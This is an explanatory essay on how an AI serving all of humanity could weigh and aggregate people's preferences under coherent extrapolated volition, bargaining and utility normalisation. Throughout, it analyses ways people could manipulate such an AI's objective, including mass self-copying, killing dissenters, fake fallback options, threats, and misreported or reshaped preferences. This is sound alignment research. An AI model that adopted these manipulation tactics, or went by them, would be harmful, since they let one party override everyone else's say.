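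He also thinks that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. A commenter on the Arbital page disagrees and imagines five people with different preferences. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes the AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, prefers to weight people by their present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thinks none of these options stands out enough to keep people from arguing for another.

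The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to work against the project. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and these people are well placed to obstruct the project. This is a good point about incentives, but the commenter's rule would reward whoever can do the most damage. Carol's rule does have one advantage over Alice's. A man who copies himself a trillion times has no more money than before, so the copies would add little to his weight under Carol's rule but a great deal under Alice's.

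### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

In Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), it is 2045 and the Singularity Institute will start coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in a week. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can scan a brain and run it as a program (an upload), but his uploads run too slowly for him to catch up. He realises that he may be able to influence CEV by making copies instead, since it gives all humans equal weight and uploads surely count as human. He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical copies compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI counts identical copies only once, he gives each a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so they just fit.

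If there are *N* other people and *n* copies, the other people's share of the weight is

*N*/(*N* + *n*).

With 8 billion people and a trillion copies, that is 8/1,008, or 0.8%. With 10 billion people it is still just under 1%.

Someone could also gain weight this way by accident. One reader of the story imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches, each testing a different hypothesis, before merging them. If the AI reads people's preferences while he is split, he dominates the result.

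Other readers thought Dr. Evil's plan would defeat itself, because a trillion copies who each want to rule the world want a trillion different rulers, and their wishes cancel out. That would stop a man who wants to be in charge, but not one who wants the world to be a certain way and doesn't care which copy arranges it. Some also hoped that Dr. Evil would turn out to be kinder once the AI had extrapolated his wishes. He might, but CEV's safety would then depend on the attacker's good character.

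### Discounting the copies

The AI could count very similar minds as one, but this would also reduce the weight of ordinary people who are alike. One commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* warned that insane people would then count heavily, while the basic precepts of Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. Another compared the idea to an election with one vote per party, in which a handful of cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Somebody would also have to decide how similar minds must be to count as one, and whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two strangers.

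A gentler version gives each further copy less weight. If Dr. Evil wants to destroy the world, his own wish counts for 1, the first copy's for 1/10, the next copy's for 1/100, and so on. However many copies he makes, the total is at most

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9.

The commenter who suggested this would apply the series to all the people who share a goal. But then 8 billion people who want the world to survive would have a combined weight of no more than 10/9, while Dr. Evil and a single copy would have 1.1. To avoid this, the series must apply only to copies, so the AI again has to decide what a copy is.

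Weighting minds by unique experience avoids that question. Someone who has lived 300,000 hours, about 34 years, would count fully, and a copy with one hour of its own would count for 1/300,000. A trillion such copies would count as much as 3.3 million people. The commenter who raised this idea gave it up after miscalculating that ten trillion copies with an hour each would outweigh everyone else. Eight billion people with 300,000 hours each have 2,400 trillion hours in total, so Dr. Evil would need 240 times as many copies to match them. The defence is better than the commenter thought, but someone with enough fast computers could still produce the extra hours. It would also give old people more weight than young ones.

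Another suggestion was to weight minds by how much computing they will do. Compressed copies that never run would then get no weight, but anyone who could afford more computers would still gain weight.

Or the AI could count every human mind that could exist, not just those that do. Copying would then be pointless, because all the possible Dr. Evils would already be in the count. Wei Dai replied that this requires a definition of "human" that separates human minds from other possible minds. A designer might choose a typical mind and include every mind within a certain distance of it, but whoever chooses the typical mind controls the result. If the designer uses the average of existing people, Dr. Evil can shift the average with his copies. Another commenter proposed using existing people only to mark the boundary of humanity and counting every possible mind inside it. Adding near-identical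 copies would hardly move this boundary, though someone could still move it by killing the people at its edge.

### Letting a smaller group go first

One commenter proposed starting with biological adults who are not uploads, duplicates or mentally ill, and letting their CEV decide whom to add. To be safe, the first round would also leave out people conceived through IVF and perhaps anyone born after 2005, an early version of a cut-off date. The commenter argued that the first round could later add anyone it had wrongly left out, but couldn't remove ten trillion copies it had wrongly let in, because they would outvote everyone else.

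Other readers of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* found this arbitrary. Mental illness is hard to define precisely, and children may understand needs that most adults have forgotten. Excluding people because of how their parents conceived them could also encourage prejudice, and the exclusion is temporary only if the people included agree to end it. Still, the argument about mistakes is sound, and Yudkowsky's case for leaving out animals relies on it too. Excluding uploads would stop Dr. Evil, since he can't produce a trillion biological adults in a week.

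A different proposal includes everyone but lets the CEV of a few moral philosophers set the rules for weighting. The philosophers would probably count a trillion copies of Dr. Evil as one person. A critic asked who would choose the philosophers, and mockingly suggested a third group to do it. The proposer answered that the philosophers only have to care about weighing people fairly and needn't know what humanity wants, so choosing them is far easier than writing the AI's goals. Someone then suggested asking everybody what is fair, expecting Dr. Evil's copies to admit that they didn't care. Another reader pointed out that an evil person might sincerely believe it fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe.

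Yudkowsky also describes a way for a chosen group to check the result, on Arbital:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. This can only accept or reject the result.
3. If it rejects the result, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's volition that would ignore everyone else if it had the power.
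4. The contributors' CEV judges the new result. If it rejects this one too, the AI shuts down.

He designed this for a different danger, that 90% of people might happily own artificial people as slaves. It would work quite well against Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil's copies contributed nothing, so they would have no weight in the check, and the second attempt would leave out their wish to overrule everyone. It would help less against the scientist with trillions of branches, who may care about other people and so would still dominate the second attempt. The contributors could only reject that attempt and shut the AI down. Because only contributors would have this veto, people would have a reason to fight over who counts as one.

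### Killing people instead of copying them

Dr. Evil could also kill everyone who disagrees with him, which one commenter called an easier way to hack CEV. How easy it is depends on how many people already agree with him. A group that makes up 40% of humanity would become half of it by killing one in three of the others, but a group of 1% would have to kill about 99% of them. Discounting copies wouldn't prevent this, because the survivors would never have copied themselves.

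Another commenter wanted the AI to ignore any change in population that someone causes on purpose, whether by cloning, birth control or murder. A critic objected that nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to make up for those Rome killed. The commenter replied that Rome wasn't trying to influence CEV, and that an heir who kills the other heirs usually loses his share of the inheritance. But the commenter conceded that an heir who kills them before the will takes effect may keep his share, and Dr. Evil would certainly act before the AI starts. The AI would also have to judge motives, as it would if it discounted tastes that people acquired on purpose. A government that encourages large families may want more workers, more soldiers and more weight in CEV all at once.

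### Does CEV count people at all?

Mitchell Porter, commenting on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, thought the attack rested on a misreading, since the C in CEV stands for "coherent", not "collective". In his view, the AI would study how human minds make decisions, work out an ethical ideal from that, and only then apply it to everyone. It wouldn't need to examine many brains, so extra copies would add nothing.

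This would defeat Dr. Evil, but it isn't quite what the 2004 paper describes. Yudkowsky defined the target as an extrapolation of individual minds and their effects on one another, even if the AI only approximates it. He also made coherence increase as more people agree, and a trillion near-identical people agree about almost everything. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to do it, so the remaining 0.8% might block some of Dr. Evil's plans if they objected strongly enough. The Last Judge could also still switch the AI off. But either way, Dr. Evil would have stopped CEV from working. If he only wants to prevent the AI from doing something, the lower threshold for a "no" makes his task easier.

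The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that the AI could deter copying by committing to kill all the copies of anyone who had made a trillion of them. Anyone who understood its code would foresee this and not make the copies, which would leave people better off. Wei Dai asked whose utility this commitment was supposed to increase. If the AI starts after the copying, Dr. Evil has 99% of the weight, so punishing him would be a terrible idea by the AI's own measure. Alexander agreed and withdrew the suggestion, saying that the AI would deter only later imitators. The programmers could still build in the threat beforehand, while their own values are not yet Dr. Evil's. They would have to define copying in advance and be willing to kill a trillion minds for something their original did.

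Wei Dai wrote the story because he had come to suspect that preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, is seriously wrong. He wasn't looking for a fix. Another reader objected that CEV is not a moral theory of this kind, although it might end up recommending one. Wei Dai answered that the two share the principles that Dr. Evil exploits, which are to give people what they want instead of what you think is good for them, and to give everyone equal weight. Carl Shulman noted that a similar problem arises for utilitarians who want to maximise happiness, and for any method that requires counting people.

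Shulman's diagnosis seems better, since an AI that promoted happiness would also have to decide how to count a trillion happy copies. Copying can't affect an AI that follows only its builder's wishes, because it counts nobody else, but everyone except the builder has a reason to fight over who gets to build it. Wei Dai leaned towards this option, though Yudkowsky's firm commitment to equal weights made him wonder whether he was missing something.

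### Votes for copies and AI systems

Copying threatens elections in the same way. The forum post *Ideas wanted* asks whether democracy can or should survive when one person can become many. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either regulate their production or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

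Bostrom and Shulman separate how much a mind matters morally from how much political power it should have. They hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, and that a mind's moral status doesn't depend on how it came into existence. On this view, the AI couldn't ignore the suffering of Dr. Evil's copies once they were running. But Bostrom and Shulman would allow laws that give the products of illegal mass copying less political power than similar minds created in other ways, because this reduces the incentive to make them. An AI following this approach could care about the copies' welfare without letting them decide the future.

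The authorities would also have to find the copies, and Dr. Evil's archive is just a file on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, which includes monitoring privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that examines a computer, reports whether it found a crime, then discards its memories of the inspection.

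*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, an attempt to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds that the Declaration's basic concepts may not fit. In a reply to the post, someone who appears to be one of the list's two authors calls the list the wreckage of an abandoned book. The criticism is fair about counting, because it is far from clear what one individual AI would be. A company can run the same language model in thousands of simultaneous conversations and train slightly different versions of it. If each conversation counts as an individual, the company can add voters by opening more conversations. If each version counts, it can add them by making small changes to the model, much as Dr. Evil gave each copy a unique experience.

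Bostrom and Shulman think it's unclear whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree, so nobody needs to give them votes yet. They also suggest that closely related AI systems might share rights and responsibilities, just as we hold a person responsible for what they did years ago. If these systems also shared a single vote, neither Dr. Evil nor the company would gain by copying. A shared vote wouldn't stop someone from creating a trillion unrelated minds that all want the same thing, so society would still have to control who may create minds and how many.

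## Bargaining in place of a common scale (from 2009)

CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it gives Ann and Bob no answer when they want different things from the same car. People who disagree like this usually negotiate. They don't need to know whose gain is larger, because each can accept any deal that is better for them than no deal. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested settling conflicts between moral theories through negotiation, and Yudkowsky later borrowed the idea for CEV. The mathematics comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950).

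### The largest product of gains

Suppose Ann and Bob want to buy a car together and must choose between two ways of programming it, X and Y. If they can't agree, they don't buy the car, and this outcome is called their fallback point. Nash's method is to measure how much each person gains over the fallback point under each option, multiply the two gains, and choose the option with the largest product.

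| | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| X, Bob's scale × 100 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 900 |
| Y, Bob's scale × 100 | 4 | 400 | 404 | 1,600 |

Multiplying Bob's numbers by 100 changes which option has the larger sum, but Y has the larger product either way. Rescaling one person's numbers multiplies every product by the same factor, so it never changes which option has the largest product.

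Many other rules ignore scales too, so Nash needed three further assumptions to derive this one. The parties never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. And removing deals they would not have chosen doesn't change which deal they choose.

These assumptions lead the parties to the deal with the largest product of gains. We can rescale both people's utilities so that this deal gives each a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal, and otherwise the (1, 1) deal, would have a product above 1, but the largest available product is 1. We can then add imaginary deals until the list is symmetrical, still with no sum above 2. The first two assumptions imply that the parties choose (1, 1) from this longer list, and the third implies that they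 also choose it from the real one.

In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his own. A rule that added their numbers would leave the ball with Bill, because it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. The gains would then be 14 and 4, and their product would fall from 60 to 56.

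Harsanyi's premises lead to a sum. Nash's rule uses a product instead, so it has to break the premise that the group follows the axioms of expected utility. If one deal gives everything to Ann and another gives everything to Bob, both have a product of 0. A coin toss between them gives each person half in expectation, which has a positive product, so the rule ranks the toss above either deal. Anyone who agreed with Diamond that the toss is fairer will like this.

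### Better alternatives and threats

Ann can get a better result by improving her alternative, though not by claiming to care more about everything. Suppose a colleague offers her a regular lift to work if she and Bob don't buy the car, and the lift is worth 3 units to her. Her gains from X and Y fall to 6 and 1. The products are now 6 × 1 = 6 for X and 1 × 4 = 4 for Y, so X wins, although she likes the two options as much as before.

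Nash also let the parties agree on a lottery, which makes the change smaller. The best lottery gives X a 27% chance before the offer and a 57% chance after it. Ann's expected utility still rises by 1.5 units, and Bob's falls by 0.9.

The lift could be made up. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, warns that someone bargaining over a shared AI system may exaggerate how well they could do without it. Nash avoided the problem by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences, but an AI that has to ask people for their preferences can't assume this. Ann could say that Y gains her 1 unit instead of 4, and X would win by 9 to 4. X would also win if she really came to dislike Y.

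Ann could also make Bob's alternative worse. Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without consent, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to threats. Suppose Ann says that without a deal she will drive a noisy old car past Bob's house every night, which would leave him 2 units worse off. Avoiding this adds 2 units to his gain from either option, so X scores 9 × 3 = 27 and Y scores 4 × 6 = 24. The threat, unlike the colleague's lift, creates nothing of value for anyone, but it gets Ann X as long as carrying it out would leave her less than 1 unit worse off.

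Copying can work too. If Ann has her lift and Bob adds an identical copy of himself to the negotiation, X scores 6 × 1 × 1 = 6 and Y scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so Y wins again. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a version of Nash's rule that prevents this by giving each party a weight and raising its gain to that power. If Bob and his copy each have half of Bob's original weight, Y scores 1 × 4^½ × 4^½ = 4, as it did with one Bob. This would stop Dr. Evil from gaining anything with his trillion copies, provided the AI knew that they should share one person's weight.

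### A parliament of delegates

Bostrom asked how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. He imagined a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. In the version for CEV, each delegate represents one person's extrapolated wishes.

In an ordinary parliament, 51% of the delegates could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore had them bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, which gives even a small group something to trade. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates act as though they didn't know this.

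Suppose vegans hold 10% of the seats, and the parliament has to decide whether to protect animals and how to use the other planets. On the vegans' own scale, winning on animals is worth 10 and winning on planets 1. For everyone else, winning on animals is worth 1 and winning on planets 10. Without a deal, the vegans have a 10% chance of getting their way on each issue:

- vegans: 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1
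- everyone else: 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9

If the vegans concede on planets in return for animal protection, each side gets 10, so both prefer the deal. Arbital gives this as a reason why animal-rights activists needn't try to seize control of CEV, since they can use their limited influence on the issue they care about most.

The trade works only if both issues are negotiated together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with an agent who is torn equally between two moral theories and faces two choices. One choice has high stakes for the first theory and low stakes for the second, and the other choice is the reverse. If she treats the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each under Nash's rule, and both theories have an expected score of 0. If she treats them as one decision, each choice goes to the theory for which it has higher stakes, and both theories score 9. Whoever sets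 a parliament's agenda can therefore decide which deals are possible.

A parliament also can't protect a minority from a majority that cares just as intensely. In Arbital's example, 90% of people want artificial slaves, and the other 10% may have nothing to offer that the majority would value as much.

### Bargaining with people who want a hell

A forum post by Thomas Cederborg, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes a much worse failure. A few fanatics sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Both groups' delegates act as if votes for this have some chance of succeeding. The heretics' delegates will therefore vote for a lesser punishment if that is the only way to get the fanatics' delegates to give up the worst one. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

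Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, and put numbers on it. Suppose 99% of people would use the world's resources to build a heaven, worth 1 to them, while 1% would rather build a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to its victims. A future with neither is worth 0. The fallback is a random dictator, so if bargaining fails, the 99% expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

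Everyone else would do slightly better to give the fanatics every resource on condition that nobody builds a hell. The fanatics may also refuse to accept anything less. If hell is worth 100 to them and owning everything is worth 1, a 1% chance of hell is worth as much to them as owning everything.

The result depends on how much the fanatics want hell. If hell were worth only as much to them as owning everything, they would prefer any share above 1% to the fallback. With weights of 99 and 1, the weighted Nash rule would then let everyone else keep 98% of the resources. But with the same numbers, the fanatics get everything once hell is about 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, and a superintelligent AI could probably build a hell that bad. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition under which a view with very little weight determines the outcome because the fallback is terrible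 for everyone else.

Yudkowsky was describing people who really want a hell, but a delegate who convincingly pretends to want one gets the same concessions. The rule also gives people a reason to become crueller, and extrapolation might not undo the change.

Yudkowsky concluded that bargaining should not start from a random dictator, and that anyone who can't reliably see why, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. It is less clear where bargaining should start instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a fallback that gives each party the worst outcome it could face, which would guarantee that the fallback includes hell. They also consider a fallback in which nothing is done, but find no choice uniquely compelling.

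For an AI serving all of humanity, a fallback of doing nothing might leave the world as it is. This favours people who are already rich and comfortable, because they need a deal less. It may also give fanatics a veto. If every party must do at least as well as under the fallback, someone who sincerely prefers no AI to one that spares heretics can block any deal that spares them.

Dropping the imaginary lottery would take away the fanatics' power, but Cederborg points out that a bare majority could then do anything it liked to everyone else. He would rather give people more control over preferences that concern them. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. A preference for torturing heretics fails both tests, so the fanatics could no longer use it as a threat.

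This change is promising because it limits what people can bargain with instead of adjusting how much weight they have. But the AI would have to judge what counts as concern. A fanatic might sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. Many ordinary preferences are also about other people. If Steve is a violent criminal, he may not approve of his neighbours' wish to see him in prison, so they would have to present it as a wish for their own safety.

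### Parties who disagree about the facts

So far, the parties have wanted different things but agreed on the probabilities. Critch studied two parties who build a machine together but have different beliefs about the world. He had in mind companies or countries that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems, and hoped that easier bargaining would make cooperation more attractive.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 0 units of utility from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, which both prefer to the 20 from sharing equally.

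No robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights would do this. If Alice has between one third and two thirds of the weight, such a robot always halves the cake. If she has more, she always gets the whole cake, and if she has less, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these outcomes tie, but Critch proves that every fixed-weight policy is still worse than the bet for at least one of Alice and Bob.

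He also proves, more generally, that if no alternative would give both parties a better deal, the machine must be judging each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. If they made the same predictions about three separate cakes and all three looked red, the ratio would be 729 to 1.

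Alice then has almost complete control because she predicted the colour of some cakes, which seems a poor reason to ignore what Bob wants. Critch replies that both parties would choose this arrangement in advance, but they would do so only because each is confident that the other is wrong. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, each can expect only 15 units from the bet, less than from sharing. Mongin and d'Aspremont raised the same problem for Harsanyi's theorem. Critch assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which rules out cases where Bob hasn't heard something Alice knows.

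The result also doesn't determine the starting weights. Serving Alice alone is efficient in Critch's sense, since no change could help her, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights from some fallback. Critch acknowledges that they may misreport their beliefs as well as their preferences. And because the weights depend on what the machine observes, Alice might shine a red lamp on the cake to raise hers.

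### Agreeing on norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people instead negotiate the norms for each kind of AI system. They want many systems with different roles rather than one powerful AI aligned with all of humanity. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

They object to aggregation partly because it is intractable and gives people reasons to misreport. They also think it misreads what people say. A rater who calls an answer harmful is judging it by a particular norm, but developers treat her judgment as what she prefers all things considered. They argue that agreement copes better with contested values and respects people as separate individuals. They offer this as part of a broad research agenda, not as a decisive case.

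For Ann and Bob, this means discussing how self-driving cars should behave on residential streets instead of how much each of them minds ten minutes or a noisy evening. That could make them more honest, because Ann also lives on a street and Bob sometimes takes a car. A rule that suits Ann as a passenger may annoy her at home. Having many systems with separate norms also lowers the stakes, whereas Cederborg's fanatics can demand so much because a single decision settles the whole future.

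But Ann and Bob still need to know what happens if they don't agree. Bob can hold out for a very low speed limit if self-driving cars have to stay off the road until there is a rule, while the manufacturer can hold out if the cars can drive at any legal speed in the meantime. Ann and Bob also have a reason to argue about who is affected, since Bob would like to include everyone who lives near a road and Ann everyone who has to get to work. Agreeing on norms means they don't have to compare how strong their preferences are, but the outcome still depends on what happens without an agreement and on who takes part.

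Developers would also have to find out which norms people accept. Raters who care about the result could judge proposed norms dishonestly, like the raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' 2025 model. Holding separate votes on each question, which Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed in 2026, could remove the reason to lie, but it would also rule out the vegans' deal, because that deal links two questions. If the parliament allows such deals, delegates can pretend to care about the planets to get something in return for giving them up.

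## Putting everyone's utility on one scale (from 2011)

An AI could give everyone equal influence and add up their utilities, instead of having people bargain from a fallback point. Stuart Armstrong's *CEV-inspired models* (2011) suggested this for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, thought people were arguing about CEV without an explicit model, so he offered a deliberately simple one for others to improve. In his model, the AI predicts what each person would choose in many hypothetical situations. If those choices contradict one another, it predicts how the person would want to remove the contradiction. This gives each person a utility function, which the AI scales to run from 0, if it works completely against them, to 1, if it does exactly what they want. The AI then adds up the scaled utilities.

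The mathematician John Isbell had proposed this scale for games in 1959. In 1999 the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions and called it relative utilitarianism. It is also Hausman's zero-one rule. Armstrong said it took little effort to use, and he and his colleagues later compared it with other scales.

### Three ways to set the scale

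To normalise a utility function, we divide it by some measure of how widely it varies. Three measures have had the most attention:

- Equal range divides by the person's best outcome minus their worst.
- Mean-max divides by their best outcome minus the average, which is what they could expect from a random choice.
- Equal variance divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

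Suppose an AI has five options, and a random choice would be equally likely to pick any of them. Ann wants only the first. Bob's favorite is the second, but he would be fairly content with the third or fourth.

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The three methods then give these totals for the two leading options:

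| | Divide Ann by | Divide Bob by | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Equal variance | 0.40 | 0.354 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| Mean-max | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 1.72 |

Ann gets her way under equal range, and Bob gets his under the other two methods. All three apply the same formula to Ann and Bob, so a designer who wants to be impartial still has to choose among the methods.

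*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Armstrong, 2019) interprets the difference in terms of how much of their own utility a person would give up to switch from one way of deciding to another. Under equal range, they switch from letting a nemesis who wants the exact opposite decide everything to deciding everything themselves. Under mean-max, they switch from a random choice to their own. Each method scales people's utilities so that this amount is the same for everyone. Ann would give up as much as 0.8 to replace a random choice with her own, while Bob would give up only 0.58, because a random choice often gives him something he likes. Mean-max therefore scales Bob's utility up more. Equal variance depends on squares of utilities and doesn't fit this interpretation.

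In an earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong said that mean-max appealed to him most, since an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. He couldn't see why the worst possible outcome should matter, and suspected that counting it would expose people to extortion. But when he compared the methods' formal properties, equal range did best.

### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge each method by whether it gives everyone "equal say", and argue instead that only equal variance does this. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to treat each theory fairly, but the same mathematics applies to people's utilities.

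The paper first tests the methods on examples. Suppose Cy objects only to option 1, so he rates it 0 and each of the other four options 1. His preferences are the opposite of Ann's, so an impartial method should make the two cancel out. Equal range and equal variance do this, but mean-max divides Ann's utilities by 0.8 and Cy's by 0.2, so his objection to option 1 counts four times as much as her wish for it.

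Equal range gives too much weight to people who rate every option as either best or worst. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, lying is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so even 1% is enough to forbid the lie. Equal variance reduces this problem. A person who puts half of all options at 1 and half at 0 has a large standard deviation, while someone who sees small differences between most options and large ones only at the extremes has a small one. Scaling both to the same variance gives the second person's ordinary preferences more weight relative to the first person's.

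MacAskill and colleagues then give two general arguments. In the first, they treat a utility function over *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options can't affect the decision, so they measure a person's say by the distance to the nearest indifferent function. For Ann, this is the function that rates every option 0.2, and the distance is

√(0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) = 0.89.

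Bob's distance is 0.79. This distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising it means equalising variance. But this result depends on using ordinary distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports equalising range. MacAskill and colleagues accept that ordinary distance isn't obviously correct here.

Their second argument uses the idea of voting power and contains the main theorem. Suppose we know nothing about what everyone else will want, and we add a tiny weight for Ann. Take two options whose normalised utilities for her differ by *d*. Her weight changes the choice between them only if the others are almost evenly divided, which has a probability proportional to *d*. When her weight does change the choice, she gains *d*, so her expected gain from this pair is proportional to *d*². Averaged over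 all pairs, *d*² is twice the variance of her normalised utilities. The theorem states that everyone's expected gain is the same, in normalised units, if and only if everyone has the same variance.

The proof needs some assumptions about our ignorance. The others' combined utilities must vary smoothly, with almost no combination ruled out. Relabelling the options must not change any probability, and each option's availability must be independent of the others'. A technical condition keeps the averages finite. If we count only how often Ann changes the decision, not how much she gains, *d* replaces *d*², and the same argument favours equalising the average gap between two random options.

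MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that a theory can't be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. This objection has less force when the utilities belong to people, who can be treated unfairly. But people can also have little at stake. Because the division magnifies small preferences, someone who is nearly indifferent between all five options gets the same say as someone for whom they mean life or death. A designer could defend this as a fair way to limit utility monsters, or as a convention, but it is much harder to believe that everyone's preferences are equally strong.

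The assumption of ignorance is also unrealistic. An AI that serves humanity will know that nearly everyone wants to avoid a nuclear war, so the options won't look symmetrical. Someone whose strongest wishes are already popular also benefits less from having influence than the theorem assumes.

### When equal variance discourages lying

Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that Owen Cotton-Barratt found equal variance to be resistant to lying when a person doesn't know what the others' utilities will be. Armstrong adds that he didn't fully understand the point, and the theorem itself is about fairness, not lying.

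The same calculation suggests why it could be true, at least when each person has a small weight and the theorem's assumptions hold. If Bob lies, his chance of changing a choice depends on the gap he reports, but his gain depends on the true gap. His expected gain is proportional to the covariance between his true and reported utilities, divided by the standard deviation of the reported ones, which is highest when he reports the truth. Suppose Bob exaggerates by rating options 2, 3 and 4 at 1 and the others at 0. Under equal variance, his expected gain falls by 15%, because exaggerating increases his standard deviation and so shrinks his scale. Under equal range, exaggerating doesn't shrink his scale, and his expected gain rises by 18%.

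The protection disappears once people know something about each other. Under equal variance, Ann's favorite, option 1, loses to option 2 by 2.78 to 2.82. If she knows that option 2 is the only serious rival, she can rate options 3, 4 and 5 at 0.5 instead of 0. Her ratings then vary less, so the method stretches them. Option 1 rises to 3.44, options 3 and 4 reach 2.99, and option 2 stays at 2.82.

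Ann could also make this change sincerely. Normalisation fixes the overall size of her preferences but not their relative strengths, so she gains by caring less about most differences and keeping the one that matters. Learning to hate moderate speed put her at risk of a miserable ride, but here she only has to become fonder of three options that the AI won't choose, so the change may do her almost no harm.

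A reader of *CEV-inspired models* pointed out that the equivalent trick for equal range is to flatten the ends of one's utility function. Suppose Bob's scale runs from a nightmare at 0 to paradise at 1, and the outcomes he can realistically expect lie between 0.50 and 0.52. If he stops caring about differences above 0.52 and below 0.50, that gap fills his whole scale and counts fifty times as much. But he would also no longer mind a nightmare more than a slightly disappointing life, so his utility function would give the AI no more reason to protect him from one than from the other.

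Another reader suggested that the AI work out what people would want if they expected it to follow a randomly chosen person, and then apply a better rule to those preferences. People who expected that would have no reason to distort their preferences, so this could undo Ann's change as well as her lie. But the AI would have to predict how people's wishes would have developed if they had expected a different AI, and people who understood the plan would know what it would actually do.

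### Outcomes that nobody expects

Suppose two people want the same things, except that one also strongly wants the number of stars in the Milky Way to be odd. If this wish takes up 90% of her utility range, all her other preferences share the remaining 10%. In any dispute about food or noise, she then counts for a tenth as much as the other person, because of a wish that will never come up.

Armstrong's version partly avoids this, because it measures the range between the best and worst that the AI could do for a person. If the AI can't change the number of stars, the wish doesn't affect her weight. But a sufficiently powerful AI could destroy a star, and her weight in disputes about food would then fall even if nobody intended to use that power.

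Readers of *CEV-inspired models* discussed a milder example. Two people like cookies equally, and one of them also hates whippings. If ten cookies matter 10 units to each of them and a whipping matters another 10 to him, his range is 20 and hers is 10, so the AI counts her cookies twice as heavily even though nobody would choose to whip him. Armstrong replied that the AI could first remove every option that is worse for someone and better for nobody. This fails if someone else enjoys watching whippings, because the whipping is then better for one person and stays on the list. The cookies of the person who hates whippings then count for less again.

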